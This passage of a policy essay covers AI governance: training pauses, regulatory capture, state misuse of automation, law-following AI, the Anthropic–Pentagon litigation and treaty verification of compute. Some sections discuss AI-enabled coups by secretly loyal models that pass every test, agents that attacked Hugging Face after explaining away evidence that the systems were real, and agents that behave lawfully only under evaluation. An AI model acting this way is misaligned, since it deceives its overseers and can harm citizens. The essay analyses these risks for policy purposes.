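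Amodei also offered in September to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. His November outline would give them "employee-like access". Such evaluators might have pressed OpenAI to act on the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that invites evaluators in can revoke their access if they annoy it, and they have no power to stop a training run.

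No American law in force appears to have required the pauses or the evaluators. California can fine a developer for breaking the safety framework it published, so a company that had promised to pause in such circumstances would have had some legal reason to do so. But the company chooses what to promise and can revise the framework later. In June, export controls gave the Commerce Department a way to cut off foreign users, but no obvious way to end a training run inside the United States.

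Financial commitments discourage AI companies from pausing training. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel is about $41 billion a year, or $4.8 billion during a six-week pause. The company could use the machines for other work during the pause, so not all of that money would be wasted. But the pause would be harder to justify to shareholders if a competitor kept training. A legal duty to pause that applied to both companies would remove much of that difficulty.

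### Would regulation do more harm than good?

The most common worry is lost innovation. Delaying a model that finds software flaws by a month also delays the repairs, and a regulator who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products will tend to be too cautious. But the figures companies cite for this cost are weak. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) examines an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure based on the trade group's own assumptions.

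A government can also start with the measures that delay products least. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers as ways to prepare without creating large barriers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour rules that would impose little burden even if the feared risks never appeared, and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. This approach works well for reporting but not for a power to block a release, which is valuable only if a regulator sometimes uses it. Even so, the lack of a settled procedure can harm a company more than having one. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks because the government used an export rule that Anthropic could obey only by shutting the models down.

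Small companies raise a different objection, that they can't afford to comply while a rival with hundreds of lawyers can. Most of the American proposals exempt them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier version of the House bill that applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In the FRONTIER Act, the strictest checks begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Amuse on X accepts that this protects a new company at first, but fears a shortage of licensed assessors later. If only a few firms could do the work, a growing developer might run out of money while waiting for an appointment. The bill would have government auditors examine that market every year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

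A national regulator also has little power over developers abroad. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home much more easily than they can control its development around the world. If one country slowed its companies, others might overtake them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would stop being true if they took the lead. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how much Chinese companies would slow down.

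The pensioner's government has the opposite problem, because every developer of the strongest systems is foreign. It could ban the sale of an untested model at home, but that would not stop an agent abroad from breaking into her clinic's computers. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that developers might pay more attention to her government if it acted with other countries. For now, her safety depends mostly on rules that American officials and legislators write for Americans.

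Those rules may also end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against arbitrary shutdowns, but the threshold for harm is high. An agent that emptied 10,000 pensioners' accounts of £6,000 each would cause £60 million of damage, far too little to qualify. Amodei's later outline would let the government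 block models that failed independent safety tests.

A self-regulating body for the industry would carry a similar risk. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes interest in one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would rather have Congress create an expert public agency. They cite two legal scholars who consider regulation by presidential pressure less open, accountable and stable than regulation by statute.

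Rasser argues that the danger of capture is a reason to build such an agency, because under the June order one company's unconfirmed claim about a competitor's models already determined what the public could use. He would give the agency its own budget, defined emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. I see no reason to doubt that this would improve on a private letter, but it would not remove politics. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Nobody has shown that the June order was a punishment, but a government that can switch off a company's models at short notice could use that power to make the company drop such limits.

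## What protects people when their own government holds the stronger system?

A government needs information about AI companies and power over them to protect people from private AI, but it can also use that information and power against its own citizens.

| Power over private AI | Intended use | Possible use against citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who rents chips | Find a dangerous training run | Find a newspaper or opposition party that runs its own models |
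| Licences for new models | Keep unsafe systems off the market | Refuse a model that criticises the government |
| Customer identity checks | Trace criminals | List everyone who asked an assistant about organising a strike |
| Early access for testing | Look for dangerous abilities | Use the strongest model weeks before anyone else can |
| Orders to withdraw a model | Contain a dangerous system | Switch off tools that journalists and defence lawyers rely on |

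Taking these powers away would leave the pensioner exposed to the thief and the insurer. The English philosopher John Locke described the same difficulty in his 1689 argument against absolute monarchy. He wrote that people who submit to an absolute ruler for safety from one another avoid "polecats or foxes" but let themselves be "devoured by lions". He proposed a government that is bound by law and that the people can replace.

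### When rulers need fewer people to obey them

A president who wants to ignore the constitution needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have the members dragged out, and that he had not passed on the order. Yoon denied giving that order.

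Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Most simply, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him rather than the law. He might present this as a way to save money or respond faster.

Someone at an AI developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him while behaving normally in every test. If the army and the tax office both bought that model, it could serve him inside each, and it might pass on the loyalty if it helped build its successors. Finally, a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to systems far better at hacking, planning or designing weapons than anyone else's. Any of these groups might take over the existing army, build its own armed force, or win an election and then dismantle the checks on its power.

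A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each has a probability *q* of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is only 1%, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting past all of them. A plot that needs 50 people has about a 60% chance, and one that needs five has about a 95% chance. Replacing most of the 1,000 with copies of one AI model removes nearly all of this protection if the model obeys. If one copy refuses, the others probably will too.

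Real people do not decide independently, which complicates the calculation. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. A small group that looks certain to succeed can therefore win over an army that dislikes it. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with the lead author, discusses how coups work without AI.

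It is doubtful that AI could replace enough of the people a ruler depends on. Drones need mechanics, fuel and ammunition, and data centres need electricity and spare parts, so a ruler would still need thousands of workers. But a mechanic can service a drone without knowing where it will fly that night, and so may not know to refuse. The workers could strike effectively afterwards if they still had economic leverage, but by then the ruler might have arrested the legislators.

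Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such a coup would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to seize power instead, because the plotters could not easily use people to control it during the coup. That risk should discourage careful plotters, though perhaps not overconfident ones. The argument is a forecast, since no government can yet run an army or a ministry with AI in place of people. The gradual route needs the least new technology, because an elected leader could begin with surveillance and a few obedient officials.

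### Two governments that automated accusations

Two democracies have wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of their own citizens with software much simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged benefit recipients' earnings over the year, which produced errors when those earnings were uneven. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits for the other half. The system counted her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but she received a bill unless she could prove it.

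The Dutch tax office wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013, it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who did the checks were not told why an application had scored high. A parent who had not documented a few hundred euros of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes more than €10,000.

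| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits affair |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 2015 to 2019 | Mostly 2005 to 2019 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
| Early official warning | Tribunal rulings from March 2017 | Ombudsman's report in August 2017 |
| What ended it | A Federal Court case in November 2019, which the government conceded | A reversal by the highest administrative court in October 2019 |
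| Redress | Refunds from 2020; a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 each from 2021; claims still open in 2025 |

Robodebt continued after its early tribunal losses because each ruling covered only one person. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration that her debt was invalid. The Federal Court later found that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, well above the $500 million reported in *The UBI dystopia*.

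The Dutch courts contributed to the harm. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the demands for full repayment for years before reversing its position. By then, journalists, two persistent members of parliament and the parents' lawyer had made the affair public. A parliamentary committee condemned the tax office, the ministers and the judges in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

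Both cases raise doubts about how much people are protected by clerks who could refuse. Officials in Australia objected to the averaging, and in March 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax office advised her superiors in writing that parents deserved compensation, but their superiors carried on. Human officials may be more likely to refuse to fire on a crowd than to refuse to send an unfair letter. Still, the objections left a written record, which investigators later used to show what the departments had known. If a ministry replaced those officials with obedient AI, it might never receive written objections like these.

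### Checks before the harm

Redress took years in both countries, so a check that works before the government acts would help the pensioner more. The oldest such check is the warrant, which requires an official to persuade a judge that there is good reason for a search before it happens. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. American agencies have still bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

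Warrants also do little to limit how a government uses records it already has. The pensioner's state pays her pension and collects her taxes, so its AI could learn a great deal about her without a new search. Courts can stop this too. In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that linked Dutch government databases to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law violated the right to private life. Campaign groups brought the case, so people didn't have to discover that they had been flagged before the system could be challenged. A similar challenge to Robodebt would have saved its victims several years.

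Legislatures can also forbid some uses. An American law of 1878 bars the army from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, but it would not stop a civilian police force from buying its own drones. The EU AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, and normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use. The Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon has a directive on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons, but it can rewrite that directive, which is one reason for the international talks on such weapons.

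Requiring several bodies to agree makes abuse harder if they are independent of each other. Suppose a ministry needs approval from a judge, an inspector and a parliamentary committee before it can search its combined records. If each independently approved one abusive request in ten, one in 1,000 would succeed. If all three owed their jobs to the same president and followed his lead, at least one in ten would succeed.

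Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several parties so that no small group has it alone. A court or parliament would then have AI systems good enough to examine those a ministry uses. It would need them because an inspector with two staff and a weak AI assistant could not follow what a thousand AI agents did overnight.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another possibility is to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers future agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that developers should design these agents to obey the law even when the person in charge orders them to break it, much as a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order. The agents would have legal duties without having the rights of a person.

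*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes its strictest rule for governments. Officials would have to verify that an agent will refuse illegal instructions before giving it government power. If this worked, it could restore the protection people lose when a ruler replaces clerks who could refuse illegal orders with AI agents, and perhaps strengthen it, since a model does not fear losing its job.

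In the Robodebt case, Australian government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging plan did not fit the law as it stood, so a law-following agent with access to that advice might have refused to send the first bill. In the Dutch affair, such an agent would probably have demanded full repayment until October 2019, because the highest administrative court had said the law required it. A ruler who controlled parliament could likewise change the law first, and his agents would still obey him. Someone also has to decide what an unclear law means when the agent acts. An official could divide an illegal operation into small tasks that each look lawful.

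The technical difficulty is just as serious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds some precedent for legal duties without legal personhood, including in Spanish law, but warns that an agent may appear to follow the law under evaluation and break it once oversight weakens. The attack on Hugging Face supports that worry, since some of the agents knew nobody had intended it. Even supporters such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report with 32 authors.

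### Anthropic and the Department of War

Developers can also use contracts to limit governments. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and the two have been in court since the spring.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeal court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused on the second day. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was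 a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The department's main argument is about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department cited an agency whose researchers could not get Claude to answer some of their questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. The department argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research, as saying in November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which would exclude much of what military contractors do. These restrictions are broader than the two prohibitions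 in the opinion.

Anthropic replies that the department is punishing it for a contract dispute and for its public statements about AI safety. It says Congress wrote the law for hostile suppliers. In its petition for a rehearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the appeal court's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor. It also objects that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

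The courts have disagreed because the department used two laws. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the department could not use that law against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

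The other law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a system. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the majority decided that the law did not require bad intent and that the lack of notice had not affected the outcome. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, rather than because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

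Both rulings still stand. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, but the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the other law. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full D.C. Circuit on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. The court had not decided two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would grant the rehearing. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

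Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran despite the restrictions, even after the talks had collapsed.

### Should a company have a veto?

The democratic case against a corporate veto is that voters choose the people who command the army and courts can hold them to the law, while Amodei is unelected. A company might refuse a justified operation, or change its terms after the army had come to depend on its model. A country whose defence relied on a supplier's continued consent would be under that supplier's power in Pettit's sense, even if the supplier meant well.

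Anthropic's refusal gives it less power than that description suggests, because the government can still buy a rival's product or build its own. Anthropic would have much more power if it could switch off a model in the middle of a battle, but the evidence suggests it can't. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

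A developer may also know better than a general where its model fails. Anthropic's models had explained away evidence that the computers they were attacking were real, which is a good reason not to let them choose human targets. A promise to allow only "lawful" uses protects people only as well as the law does. If an agency can legally buy location data on millions of people, it can have an AI analyse that data without breaking the promise.

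The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply far beyond this contract. According to Mondaq, the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations even if the company could not change the model afterwards. An agent trained to refuse unlawful orders would also constrain military operations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Unless Congress requires law-following AI, a secretary of war might be able to exclude it as a security risk.

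Companies should be free to refuse, and their refusals can alert the public to what a government wants to do. But citizens need limits that still apply when the next supplier agrees, and only a legislature can set those. A contract also protects only the people it names, so Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not cover the pensioner, who isn't American.

### The Council of Europe's convention

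The first binding international treaty on AI aims to protect people from their own governments. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. States that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They have more freedom in how they address other private companies, but must declare their approach.

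If an AI system froze the pensioner's payments in a country that had joined, the government would have to keep records of how it used the system and, where appropriate, give her enough information to contest the decision. She could also complain to a competent authority and would have procedural safeguards. These rights could have helped the Dutch parents who could not find out why the tax office suspected them.

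Each state implements the convention's requirements through its own law, and must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require. The convention creates no court. Its members would report to one another at a regular conference, which could interpret the convention and monitor progress but not impose penalties, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

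The largest gap is national security. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, nor most research on systems not yet in use. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private companies to limit the convention's effectiveness. If the interior ministry called the nephew's strike a threat to national security, the pensioner might lose the convention's protection.

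Existing human rights law would still apply. In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The court could review the programme even though its purpose was national security. But campaigners had filed the case in 2013, nearly eight years earlier.

The new convention is not yet fully binding on anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and would take effect at least three months after the last one required. In late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European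 Union, in May. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Until the convention takes effect, according to Portfolio, signatories must only avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, so they can take credit for supporting its protections without yet having to provide them.

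## Could states agree on limits, and check that they are kept?

The Council of Europe's convention covers how governments use AI on people, but it does not limit how capable AI systems may become. Another treaty could set such a limit, and could also restrict who may have the strongest systems or what anyone may do with them.

| What the treaty limits | Example | What inspectors must check | What it would do for the pensioner |
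|---|---|---|---|
| Building | No training above a set amount of compute | Large collections of chips | Stops stronger systems from appearing, but leaves today's in use |
| Holding | Only approved companies or states may have the strongest models | Where chips and model weights are | Keeps strong models from many criminals, but also from her own country |
| Use | No weapon that chooses human targets by itself | What each system is actually doing | Forbids the harm itself, if the holder obeys |

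A limit on building would protect her even though her country has no developers and might never sign the treaty, because an agent that was never trained can't break into her clinic. A limit on holding the strongest models would make her country depend on the states that keep them. The United States imposed a limit of this kind on its own in June 2026, with an order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

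She would need a limit on building to protect her from future agents, but only a limit on use would do much to protect her from governments, including her own, whose interior ministry could watch her nephew with models already on sale. A limit on use is the hardest to check, because a data centre that sorts patients' records looks much like one that sorts dissidents' messages. None of the proposals below would affect her insurer.

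### A ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a limit on building AI. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, common Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

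At the limit of 16 chips, reaching the training limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That training limit is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

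Scher and colleagues argue for the treaty because superintelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction. They say many experts put the chance of this at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably reject the treaty, because its drawbacks are certain. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, burdening industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

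Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in the magazine Persuasion. He says states could enforce it because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. He also thinks states may lose this chance within a few years as algorithms improve and chips shrink.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. They say that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that a ban on training comes too late once somebody has trained the dangerous system. They also estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

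Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it centralises AI chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course worse, because a few people could come to control a superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If superintelligence is still decades away, the treaty would bring the surveillance without preventing much.

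The pensioner's country has further reasons for doubt. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's governing council. Companies could keep using the strong systems they had already trained, while a country without such systems could not train its own above the limit. The ban would therefore preserve today's capability gap. It would still leave the pensioner safer than a race that widened the gap every year. The coalition might also offer members access to AI infrastructure in return for joining.

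Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the full agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and small steps to build trust, then adding the harder limits.

### An agency to set standards and inspect

A less drastic idea is an international body that sets common standards and checks whether developers meet them. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called on members of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating one. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which contains their statement, describes an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels. The statement also asks companies for compulsory testing before release and for independent evaluation.

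The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Moldova, so the call represents many countries in the pensioner's position. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no capability thresholds. It also does not explicitly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

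Even an agency without the power to stop anybody could help a small country. It could test a model and share the results with a health ministry that has no experts of its own. The call asks that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. But the agency could inspect a laboratory in California only if the American government let its inspectors in.

The UN already has a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the leaders' call (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). It warned in the brief that current safeguards are "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Such a panel can give governments an agreed account of the evidence, which small countries could not assemble alone, but it cannot inspect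 companies or give them orders.

Later that week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, welcomed the leaders' call but thought it too weak. He wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The pensioner's government could start barring companies that fail such requirements without waiting for a treaty, though it would have more influence if it acted with other countries.

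### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed in writing to any limits. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

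An incident channel addresses a narrow danger, that a state mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. Washington could call promptly to explain that it was an accident, describe what the agents were doing and help shut them down. The channel would work only if the developer noticed the break-in quickly and told its own government. OpenAI did not notice quickly in the Hugging Face case.

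If the same agents broke into the pensioner's clinic, neither government would have to notify hers. A wider agreement that any state could join, and that required members to notify the affected country, would help her more. It would also be easier to agree on than a ban, because states could join without giving up any models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

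After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China later that month, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the US broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. An unwritten agreement can still influence behaviour if both leaders mean it, but other states have no text to hold them to, and a successor may not feel bound by it.

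The wording also leaves much undefined. For example, an officer who approves 200 machine-suggested targets in an hour is involved in every decision, but spends an average of only 18 seconds on each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### How consensus weakened the talks on autonomous weapons

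Some campaigners want states, whatever else they disagree about, to agree on red lines, which are bans on specific acts or abilities that apply to everyone. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing one such line, for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols cover particular weapons.

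The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the final days:

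- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected.
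- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The majority kept giving way because they thought a weak text was better than none. A state that wants no new rules can refuse each draft and wait for a weaker one, since it can carry on as before if no text is agreed. Løvold is openly critical of the outcome, and some of what he reports comes from accounts of closed meetings, but the adopted wording is consistent with his account.

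Government experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, regretted the missed opportunity. Both assessments may be right, but the states that weakened the mandate can veto whatever the experts produce.

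A serious argument for consensus is that a treaty on autonomous weapons does little if the countries that build the weapons stay out, and that they are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. The alternative is to negotiate somewhere that decides by vote. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Those states could write a strong treaty among themselves and hope that it made such weapons harder to sell or defend in public, though it would not bind Russia or the United States. Since the convention deals with armed conflict, even a strong protocol might not stop the pensioner's own police from using armed drones against peaceful strikers.

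### Step one: know where the chips are

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips that training requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks for inspectors: stopping misuse of the chips they already monitor, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding any that a state has hidden.

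The first step is a register in which each state declares its existing chips and manufacturers report every new chip and its destination. New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the only three firms that make the high-speed memory AI chips need.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. Most of the rest belong to smaller owners or owners it could not identify. Epoch AI used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably trace more. But a register that missed only 0.1% of the total would still omit about 20,000 chips.

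### Step two: look for power and buildings

Whether 20,000 missing chips matter depends on how fast a cheat could train with them:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times California's threshold, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds). The same run on 5,000 hidden chips would take about eight years (2.5 × 10⁸ seconds).

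The larger site would be very hard to hide. Satellites can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 100 megawatts and 5,000 need about five. A state could therefore still cheat at a small site, but monitoring power and buildings would force it to work more slowly.

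He could finish sooner by linking several small sites. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would take about 290 days. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes methods that need so little communication between sites that each one can look like an ordinary computing centre. But with ten sites, he would need more staff, who might talk, and would have to steal more chips from the register. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than on spotting every secret building.

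A low limit makes violations much easier to hide. Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, 5,000 hidden chips would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in six days. MIRI, the research institute where they work, answers that supplier audits, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers together would make large projects hard to hide. That is convincing for a site with 100,000 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous projects get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first of their three tasks to fail.

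### Step three: send inspectors

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States could start this almost immediately if they agreed to let foreign inspectors in.

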